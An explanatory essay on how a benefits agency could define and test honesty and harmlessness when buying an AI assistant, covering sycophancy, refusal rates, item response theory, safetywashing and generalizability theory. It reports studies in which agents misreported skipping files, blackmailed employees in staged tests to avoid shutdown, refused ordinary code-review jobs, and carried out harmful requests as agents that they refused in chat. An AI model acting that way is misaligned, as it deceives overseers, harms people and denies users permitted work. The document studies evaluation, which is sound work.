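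Amsterdam's honesty test is closer to what the agency needs. It consists of 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not answer directly, for instance because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score of more than 30 models, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. GPT-4o, an older model, got 0.43 on honesty. The city ran the models with reasoning switched off or turned down, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use. Still, if a contract had required only a "truthful" model, GPT-5 could have ranked first or last, depending on which of the two scores the buyer used.

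A test for *flattery* has to compare the model's answers before and after the user gives an opinion. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise, such as a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, and named a preferred answer. It looked for cases where the model switched to the user's answer. The agency could likewise ask a question, then repeat it with the claimant adding, "My cousin works in your office and she told me savings don't count."

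*Hiding one's own actions* matters more now that assistants open files and carry out tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service. They compared each model's final report with a log of the files it had opened, and counted a file as read if the model had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of runs the model did not read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed to have read them all or did not mention the gap.

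The ranking depends on whether a buyer counts how often a model reads every file, how often it makes explicit false claims, or how often it misleads in any way. Claude Fable 5 read every file most often, in 47 of 100 runs. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, in 8 runs, but in another 54 it didn't disclose that it had skipped files. Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims but always disclosed skipped files otherwise, so it misled least overall. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for that model. But Grok-4.6 and Opus 5 switch places because the definition changes, and buyers would still have to choose a definition if the scenarios were better.

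Honesty can also conflict with other duties. *Trilemma* (2026) describes tests in a simulated company where an agent may have to choose between making a false statement, disclosing private information and leaving its task unfinished. A benefits assistant might face this choice if someone asks whether an ex-partner has claimed benefits. The agency's definition of honesty should allow the assistant to decline to answer.

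### Why counting refusals does not measure harmlessness

"Harmless" can mean at least three things to a buyer: the assistant refuses harmful requests, does no harm unprompted, and does not refuse harmless requests. Testers most often measure the first, because refusals are easy to count. They send the model a list of harmful requests, such as those in the HarmBench benchmark, and record how many it refuses.

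An assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score on such a list. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages to the agency, five ask for help with fraud. An assistant that refuses all five and also refuses 4% of the others will turn away about 40 honest claimants. Many of them will have asked something like "How much can I earn before I have to tell you?", which resembles a question about cheating but is what the agency wants people to ask. B's attack success rate of 2% doesn't show whether B refuses honest questions like this.

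Models sometimes refuse ordinary work. In the file-review tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's security safeguards led it to refuse all three jobs that involved code, although the user only wanted a check for problems. A test that counted refusals as safe behaviour would have given the model a higher score for these refusals.

A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may also still carry them out as an agent, meaning a model inside a *scaffold*, the software that splits up tasks, calls tools and passes text between steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. The paper also cites staged tests in which the user's request was harmless, but in up to 96% of cases agents blackmailed company employees to avoid being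 shut down. Counting refusals could not have detected this behavior, because there was no harmful request to refuse.

For the benefits assistant, the most common unprompted harm will probably be much more mundane, such as telling someone to withdraw an appeal they would have won. The agency needs three sets of test cases: requests for help with fraud, ordinary enquiries where a careless answer would cost the claimant money, and innocent questions that look suspicious. It should report the three failure rates separately, since a vendor can usually improve the fraud figure by making the assistant refuse more requests of every kind.

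### Does a model have stable dispositions at all?

All these definitions assume that an assistant has some tendency that can be measured. A claim about a tendency should state the conditions under which it holds, but people often leave them out. For example, "A is honest" might be true when a claimant asks calmly but false when the claimant is pleading.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) models behaviour as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. Suppose assistant A answers honestly 97% of the time when the user is calm and 67% when the user is insistent. On a benchmark where a fifth of the users are insistent, A scores 91%. If half of the agency's claimants are insistent, it will answer them honestly only 82% of the time.

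Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of people's behaviour comes from stable traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits are poor predictors of behaviour in a particular situation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite him and a later review for the finding that correlations between traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20, which means that a trait rarely accounts for more than about 4% of the variation in a behaviour. Some philosophers and psychologists went further and questioned whether character traits explain much at all. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics replied that the experiments were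 weak, or that a sensible idea of character already allows for such influences.

*Change is Hard* (2026) recounts how later work found more consistency. Seymour Epstein showed that behaviour becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions, and Mischel himself, with Yuichi Shoda, found that people have stable "if-then" patterns. For example, someone might reliably be blunt with colleagues and gentle with customers. William Fleeson then described a trait as a person's whole distribution of behaviour. In his data, according to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically made up 20% to 40% of the variation. A trait can therefore describe someone's average behaviour well but be a poor guide to what they will do on a particular occasion.

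Testers cannot assume that models have even this much stability. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality questionnaires containing pairs of opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but many models tended to agree with both or disagree with both. This tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, against 9–16% between people. It was weaker in the more capable models but did not disappear. An honesty test in which the right answer is usually "no" could have the same flaw, because it would reward an assistant that tends to say no.

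Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object to a wider group of tests, in which a model reads a short description of a situation and says what it would do or what would be right. To treat the answers as evidence of safety, a tester has to assume that they carry over to the model inside a scaffold, and from the described situations to real ones. They concentrate on the scaffold and give four reasons for doubt:

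- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might say outright that the model faces replacement tomorrow and could secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice this in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few options, while an agent can build a harmful plan out of steps that each look innocent.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts, often over a long period.
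- **Internal processing.** The scaffold adds memory and planning, which change how the model works through a problem.

They admit their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. How much this should worry the agency depends on what it buys. If the assistant only answers written questions, a written test is fairly close to the real job, though one-off questions would miss what happens in a long conversation. If the assistant can open case files and submit forms, the agency has to test it doing those things.

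However, models' recommendations are far from random when the situation stays the same. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) put 2,262 everyday dilemmas to 25 models, 20 times each. Even where people were evenly split, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. But models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their recommendations, since models that endorsed thinking before acting often gave impulsive advice.

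Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task and then gave them the task, under many different settings. They tested honesty by looking at how a model stated and updated its confidence. The correlation between self-report and behaviour for honesty was 0.67 within one conversation and 0.53 across separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, the correlation fell from 0.47 within one conversation to about zero across separate ones. Within one conversation, the models had apparently been following their own earlier answers, which were still in the text they were given. When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations.

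Ren and colleagues also found that, across models, those that preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones in a series of choices tended to lie less on MASK. The correlation was about −0.5 or stronger, depending on how the researchers counted unclear cases. Both measures were text tests, so the result does not answer the objection about agents.

On this evidence, some models have tendencies worth measuring, but a buyer can't assume that any particular model has a particular tendency. Sycophancy seems to depend so much on the conversation that one overall figure would mean little. The agency should name the conditions in its definition, test under several of them, and report the results separately if they vary widely.

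### Three versions of "shall be truthful"

The agency could replace its clause with any of these:

1. **Correctness.** When the published rules settle a question, the assistant gives the answer that two caseworkers agreed on in advance.
2. **Admitting gaps.** When the rules leave a question open, or the claimant has left out a necessary fact, the assistant says that it cannot give a definite answer and does not invent a rule.
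3. **Steadiness.** When the assistant has given the same answer to a neutral question three times, it keeps to that answer if a claimant pleads, insists or claims expertise, unless the claimant supplies a new fact.

Each version says what to collect and what counts as a pass. Suppose the agency writes several hundred questions for each and gets these invented results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
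| Correctness | **94%** | 88% | 83% |
| Admitting gaps | 48% | 66% | **85%** |
| Steadiness | 79% | **96%** | 84% |

Every vendor can now say that its assistant is the most truthful. Assistant A knows the rules best, but when no rule exists, it makes something up about half the time. Assistant C does best on the officials' main concern, though the agency would have rejected it for scoring 79% on the vendors' honesty benchmark.

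None of the three is safe to use alone. An assistant that always says "I can't be sure" would score 100% on admitting gaps, and one that always repeats its mistakes would score 100% on steadiness. Both would do badly on the correctness test. Averaging the three doesn't settle the matter either. C would beat B by less than a point, and only because the average counts an invented rule as no worse than a wrong answer or a change of mind. The officials should decide which failures matter most before they open the bids, because afterwards anyone with a favourite vendor can pick the definition that makes it win.

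## Checking whether a safety score measures one thing

The agency now has three definitions of truthfulness and a separate score for each. Vendors often report a single number instead. Suppose B's vendor adds a "safety score" of 75% to its bid, from a benchmark that mixes direct requests for help with crimes, similar requests inside longer stories, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Another assistant could score 75% while failing quite different items. Calling both "75% safe" makes sense only if one tendency largely determines how models perform on all the items.

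The agency can't check whether a safety score measures one thing with only three bidders, because finding out which items correlate requires answers from dozens of models. It can ask vendors to use benchmarks that someone has already audited, or benchmarks whose owners publish every model's result on every item, so that a statistician can audit them.

### Item response theory

A percentage score counts every item equally. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational and psychological testing, uses the table of who passed what to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a candidate passes an item is

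P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, which in a safety test means its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. If an item has b = 0 and a = 2, a model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of passing and a model with θ = −1 has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5 instead, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a tester learns much less from the result.

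The formula gives each model only one ability, θ, and a tester can check whether one is enough. A model that passes the easy items and fails the hard ones fits the formula well. But if one model passes the hard fraud items and fails the easy privacy items, while another does the reverse, no single ability can explain both patterns. The tester then needs a version of the formula with two or more abilities per model. To choose between versions, the tester hides some of the results, fits each version to the rest, and checks which one better predicts the hidden results.

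Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this check on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one number. Four of the five could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so high that the results could hardly separate the models. That left HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. An answer counted as a pass only if two judge models both gave it full marks.

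They hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a version gave to the actual result. Lower is better. The last column below converts the log-loss back into a typical probability.

| Version | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the true result |
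|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter model | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, best variant | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single ability. A simpler one-ability model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally well, reached 0.330. Because it is a special case of the two-parameter model, the latter's poor figure of 0.470 probably reflects the difficulty of estimating so many item parameters from 81 models. It is fairer to compare 0.258 with 0.322, the result for a one-ability variant that also gives each item a minimum chance of a pass. The three-ability version still did better in all five splits.

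Its three abilities correspond to HarmBench's own types of request: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Models' abilities on the first two types correlated at 0.79, but their ability on copyright requests correlated with those two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, rather than on whether it classifies the request as harmful.

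The copyright items are only about a quarter of the test, but that is enough for the total score to mislead a buyer. Suppose two assistants each pass 300 of the 398 items, or 75%. The first passes all 100 copyright items and 200 of the remaining 298 (67%). The second passes 50 copyright items and 250 of the remaining 298 (84%). The benefits agency should clearly prefer the second, because it has little reason to care about song lyrics.

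When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions in every split, but only from 0.293 to 0.278, or from 75% to 76% in typical probability. This small improvement gives researchers a reason to keep investigating whether harmful refusal is one attribute, but a buyer could reasonably drop the copyright items and treat the rest as one scale, at least for a rough comparison. When the analysts used software to find the groupings, anything from two to ten abilities predicted about equally well, so the data do not show how many there are.

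### Differential item functioning

Stewart and colleagues also considered who had built each model. An item shows *differential item functioning* when two groups with the same overall ability pass it at different rates. Exam boards use this idea to look for unfair questions. In the HarmBench audit, it was another way to test whether the single score measures one tendency. If one tendency explains the results, two models with equal amounts of it should have the same chance of passing each item, whoever made them.

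The audit mainly used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. Here are invented results for one item:

| Ability band | Developer X: passes, fails | Developer Y: passes, fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| High | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Call X's passes and fails in a band A and B, Y's passes and fails C and D, and the number of models in the band N. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

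α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

For this item, α = (0.75 + 1.5) / (0.25 + 0.5) = 3. The odds of a pass are three times as high for X's models as for Y's models of similar ability. An α of 1 would mean no difference.

With so few models, a ratio of 3 could easily be due to chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and flagged an item only if its actual ratio was more extreme than the most extreme ratio in 95% of those sets.

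They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They flagged 13 of the 398 items when they matched models on the single HarmBench score, but only one when they matched them separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests. This is consistent with the single score having matched models with different strengths, such as one strong on copyright requests and one strong on everything else.

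The method compares how models of similar ability do on each item, so it may flag no items even when two groups have different average scores. Closed models passed 78% of the items on average and open ones 51%, but the analysts flagged no items in that comparison because closed and open models of similar ability did about equally well on each item.

Stewart and colleagues are cautious about the result for developers. The separate ability estimates come from the same items that the analysts were testing, so they can absorb real differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they are not independent candidates. With 11 Anthropic models in three bands, each band averages fewer than four. The fall from 13 flags to one modestly supports treating HarmBench as several scales, but it is not evidence that the two developers' models behave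 alike.

Small samples are a general problem for item response theory. Human exams may have thousands of candidates, but a safety benchmark usually has more items than models to take it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. On AdvBench, a test of refusals, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. The figure rose to 68% when they added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values. A vendor that offers a short test made of "the most informative items" should be able to show a check like this.

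### Agreement across methods

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the same theory to 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks together. One underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors *refusal strictness*, *truthfulness* and *contextual harm*. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a vendor can't use one as evidence of the other.

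The three groups of benchmarks also differ in how testers mark the answers. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as judges, the two in the contextual-harm group search the answer for set phrases, and the two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and a measure of text similarity. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither falls in the refusal group. The factors might reflect three tendencies of the models, or they might partly reflect the marking methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their names for the factors as summaries of a pattern, not as validated constructs.

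Psychologists have a standard way to tell these apart. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and setting out all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Suppose researchers test 40 assistants on admitting gaps in the benefit rules and on refusing to help with fraud. They test each trait twice, once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers that a judge model marks. The invented correlations are:

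| | Gaps, multiple choice | Fraud, multiple choice | Gaps, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud, multiple choice** | 0.60 | | |
| **Gaps, judge model** | **0.35** | 0.20 | |
| **Fraud, judge model** | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0.55 |

The bold figures are correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods. High values are *convergent* evidence. The bold figures should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, including traits measured by the same method, which is *discriminant* evidence. Refusing fraud passes because its correlation of 0.70 is higher than 0.60 and 0.55. Admitting gaps fails because its two tests correlate at only 0.35, and each correlates more strongly with the fraud test in the same format. A high score for admitting gaps would therefore reflect the format more than honesty.

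Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, used this approach on five benchmarks that take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its *scorer*, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. Thirteen open models answered each set of prompts once, and all five scorers marked the same answers, so any difference between scorers on a set of prompts came from the marking alone.

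The differences were enormous. These are the results for one set of prompts, from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark:

| Scorer | What makes an answer unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question at all | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It complies in a specific and convincing way | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that the policy forbids | about 29% |
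| JailbreakBench | It gives specific harmful details | about 12% |

Across the whole study, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate moved when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scorer and 9.9 when they changed the prompts. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive. But even if the two effects were equal, the choice of scorer would be important enough to belong in the main text of a report.

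In the bids, B's attack success rate is 2% and A's is 7%, but B might be no safer than A if B's vendor counted only answers with specific harmful details while A's vendor counted anything that raised an ethical concern. The agency can check this cheaply by asking all three vendors for their full transcripts and marking them with one scorer, then with another, to see whether the order changes. It would still have to ask how hard each vendor's attackers had tried.

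In the crossed study, the order of the safest and least safe models hardly changed. Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed stayed near the bottom. Rankings in the middle were much less stable. One model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 positions depending on the prompts and scorer, and the three least stable models were all adaptations for finance or medicine. The ranking of an assistant that a vendor has adapted for benefits questions may well be just as unstable, so the agency should not rely on a ranking from a single benchmark.

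Khan and Hadfield-Menell then built the matrix, with categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For each of ten categories they asked whether different benchmarks ranked the models more alike on that category than one benchmark ranked them across categories. Four categories passed, six failed, and the margins ranged from tiny to very large:

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
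|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | **0.842** | 0.813 |
| Adult content | **0.849** | 0.843 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | **0.804** |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | **0.759** |
| Privacy | 0.290 | **0.685** |

A correlation of 0.842 means that the benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, so the agency's choice of benchmark matters less there. But 0.813 is nearly as high, which means that models that refused to help with fraud mostly refused other harmful requests too, as expected in a sample that included models stripped of their safety training. A fraud score may therefore be a good measure of a model's general willingness to refuse but contain little that is specific to fraud.

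Privacy is a more serious problem, because people will ask the assistant about ex-partners, tenants and neighbours. The benchmarks ranked models so differently on privacy that a good score on one is poor evidence of a good score on another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. In one, a user asks how they themselves could get personal details out of someone by phone, and the model explains in general terms how such calls work. Some scorers gave weight to the user's stated intention and others to how specific the answer was. The agency would have to decide which matters before using any privacy score.

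In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar effects on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 in their main analysis. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often produced rankings that agreed only weakly. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (weights of 0.275 and 0.138). When they defined format only by whether a judge model did the marking, its weight rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

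Bias benchmarks showed the same pattern. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on that benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. A concept such as bias may have many parts that need not go together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made. But a buyer still can't treat two reports as comparable just because both use the word "bias".

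### Separating safety from general capability

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, is closer to a reasoning test. It includes questions about two people in which the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the text might say only that Maria and John go to the gym together, and the question might be which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

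Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of this problem, *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. They used this sum, which captured 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. After reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer, they computed the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark.

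| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
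| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. TruthfulQA scores therefore correlated with general capability about as strongly as scores on these two maths sections correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

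Their treatment of confidence scores shows how this can happen. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts, where c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

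Only the first part measures whether the model's confidence is justified. The second part shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one assistant always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly justified, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another always reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident but gets a much better score, about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. In the study, ranking language models by Brier score almost reproduced their ranking by accuracy (a correlation of 0.96). With a measure based only on the first part, the correlation fell to 0.20. An agency that wants an assistant's confidence to be justified should ask for the first part separately.

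A high correlation with capability is not always a fault. The agency wants correct answers about benefits, and a more capable model will probably give more of them. But counting that ability under both "accuracy" and "honesty" would be a mistake. The correlation also doesn't show whether one causes the other, since developers may put more safety work into their most capable models. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would have no correlation with capability.

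Later studies have had mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models acting as agents behave dangerously, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, which measure general language ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating but scored much better on safety.

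*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, shows how much the correlation between capability and safety scores can depend on which models are sampled. Capability's correlation with the audit's misalignment measure was about −0.45 in the first 21 models but −0.16 after the sample grew to 40, though the second figure's margin of error still included values close to the first. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged near zero. Models of similar capability from different developers had different safety scores, so a buyer can't infer safety from capability even where the two are correlated overall.

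Desai and colleagues got results closer to those of 2024. They found that rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks were more closely related to capability than to one another, and reached the same conclusions for models released before and after October 2024. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more innocent ones, and the results on these two kinds of benchmark were harder to explain by a single ability than those of any other pair compared.

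All these comparisons assume that "general capability" is one thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a reasoning benchmark. In a conventional analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Models' scores on this factor rose with their number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and Kearns argues that the factor is mainly a stand-in for size. In a version of the analysis that allowed for size, there were instead two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

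One weakness in the argument is that the version that included size also rescaled the scores, to allow for performance levelling off near the top and bottom of a test. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the dominant factor disappeared in much the same way. Some of the apparent "general ability" may therefore come from treating percentages as an even scale. Kearns studied no safety benchmarks, so the thesis does not overturn the findings of Ren and colleagues, but it is a reason to ask a vendor how it calculated "capability" before accepting a claim that its safety score is independent of capability.

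### When one overall number is good enough

A vendor might reply that the agency only has to pick an assistant, and that an average can rank assistants well even if it mixes several attributes. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can do this.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the one-ability formula to six safety benchmarks and reproduced the ranking by ordinary percentage scores almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 or more. On HarmBench, 17 well-chosen items out of 400 were enough for a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. These results show that a shorter and cheaper test can replace a longer one, but not that either test measures a single trait. The percentage and the fitted ability summarize the same results, so if copyright items distort the percentage, they will distort the fitted ability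 too, and the two rankings will still agree. Spagliardi and colleagues also say that safety may not be a single trait.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) provides more direct evidence for the vendor's side. It tested 37 behaviours, including honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they formed a general factor. If the behaviours a buyer cares about rise and fall together, averaging their scores loses little information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study instead found three separate factors, and the choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Their study included over-refusal tests, which by design penalise the readiness to refuse that refusal tests reward.

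An average can also be useful when its parts are unrelated, if someone chose them for a purpose. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not be correlated, because the total is meant to summarise the baby's condition rather than measure a single trait. A buyer can build a safety score in the same way, but the weights then have to reflect how serious each failure would be, not how many items the benchmark's designers wrote for it.

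Suppose two assistants take two equally weighted tests, one of refusing requests for help with fraud and one of answering innocent questions. The first assistant scores 99% and 81%, and the second scores 90% on both, so each averages 90%. If five in every 1,000 messages ask for help with fraud, the first assistant will turn away about 189 honest claimants per 1,000 messages and the second about 100. The first will help with 0.05 frauds per 1,000 messages and the second with 0.5. The first is therefore the better choice only if helping with one fraud is worse than turning away about 200 honest claimants. The officials may disagree about that, but they can discuss it if they see both scores instead of only the average.

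Before relying on a composite, the agency should check whether the ranking stays the same under reasonable changes to the weights. On the three truthfulness tests, C narrowly leads B when the weights are equal, but if correctness counts double, B leads C by 84.5 to 83.8. A is still last, at 78.8. With the other two tests weighted equally, A stays last until correctness makes up about two-thirds of the total weight. So the composite is good enough to rank A behind the others for most purposes, but not to choose between B and C.

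## Checking whether the result holds under other test conditions

C leads B by less than a point on the equally weighted truthfulness composite. The agency has seen both assistants under only one set of test conditions, and a different search tool or a few extra lines of instructions could easily reverse their order.

### The tested model and the purchased system

The vendors' own scores are even further from the planned use. Developers usually test a bare model, while the agency is buying a system built around one. A might differ from the model behind its 91% in all of these ways:

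| | In the vendor's test | On the agency's website | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The benchmark's own | A system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives with every question | A demand for short answers cuts out exceptions to a rule |
| Retrieval | None | The system looks up benefit rules and adds them to the question | More right answers, unless the search finds last year's page |
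| Filters | Off | A filter blocks messages that mention fraud | Less help for cheats, but also for honest claimants |
| Tools | None | The assistant can open a claimant's file | It can now disclose someone's data |
| Version | One dated version | Whatever version the vendor is running | Better or worse |

Some of these differences raise scores and others lower them, so the agency can't treat the bare model's score as a worst case.

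Even careful testers can test the wrong model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discarded 2,000 records because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 3 Pro. Running a benchmark on the finished system can also interfere with how it works, because most interfaces have a single slot for standing instructions, and the benchmark's instructions may displace or conflict with the vendor's. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, a benchmark's restrictive instructions stopped one scaffold from working normally in all ten cases.

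### Generalizability theory

In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues published *generalizability theory*, a method for working out how much a score depends on the test conditions. The tester lists the conditions that would have been equally acceptable, such as other benchmarks for the same attribute, and tests every system under several of them. The tester then splits the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts.

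Suppose someone tests many benefits assistants on several benchmarks and in several set-ups, where a set-up is a combination of answer format and scaffold. The variances below are invented:

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Systems (S) | 30 | Some systems do better across all conditions |
| System × benchmark (SB) | 40 | Changing the benchmark changes which systems do well |
| System × set-up (SC) | 20 | Changing the format or scaffold changes which systems do well |
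| Remainder (R) | 10 | Three-way combinations and chance differences between runs |
| Benchmarks, set-ups and their combination | 100 | All systems' scores rise or fall together |

A larger study could give format and scaffold a row each. The *generalizability coefficient*, G, is the share of the variance in systems' relative scores that comes from lasting differences between the systems. With b benchmarks and c set-ups,

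G = S / (S + SB/b + SC/c + R/(b × c))

With one benchmark and one set-up, G = 30 / (30 + 40 + 20 + 10) = 0.30. That is roughly the correlation to expect between the systems' scores on this test and their scores on another test with a different benchmark and set-up. More testing helps by different amounts:

| Test | G |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, one set-up | 0.30 |
| The same, averaged over any number of reruns | at most 0.33 |
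| One benchmark, four set-ups | 0.39 |
| Four benchmarks, one set-up | 0.48 |
| Four benchmarks, four set-ups | 0.66 |

Rerunning the same test helps least because it averages out only chance differences between runs. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data in which language models mark students' written requests. Agreement between repeated runs with one model and one wording of the instructions was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the generalizability coefficient (G) was only 0.74 once the calculation allowed for other models and wordings. If a vendor reports nearly identical scores on five reruns, that is very little evidence of how the system would score under other conditions.

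G leaves out the variance of 100 in the last row of the variance table, because a hard benchmark that lowers every system's score by ten points does not change their ranking. However, the lower scores can put a system below a pass mark. For decisions that depend on the level of a score, Kishore recommends the *dependability coefficient*, Φ, which adds this variance to the denominator. With one benchmark and one set-up, Φ = 30/200 = 0.15, half of G.

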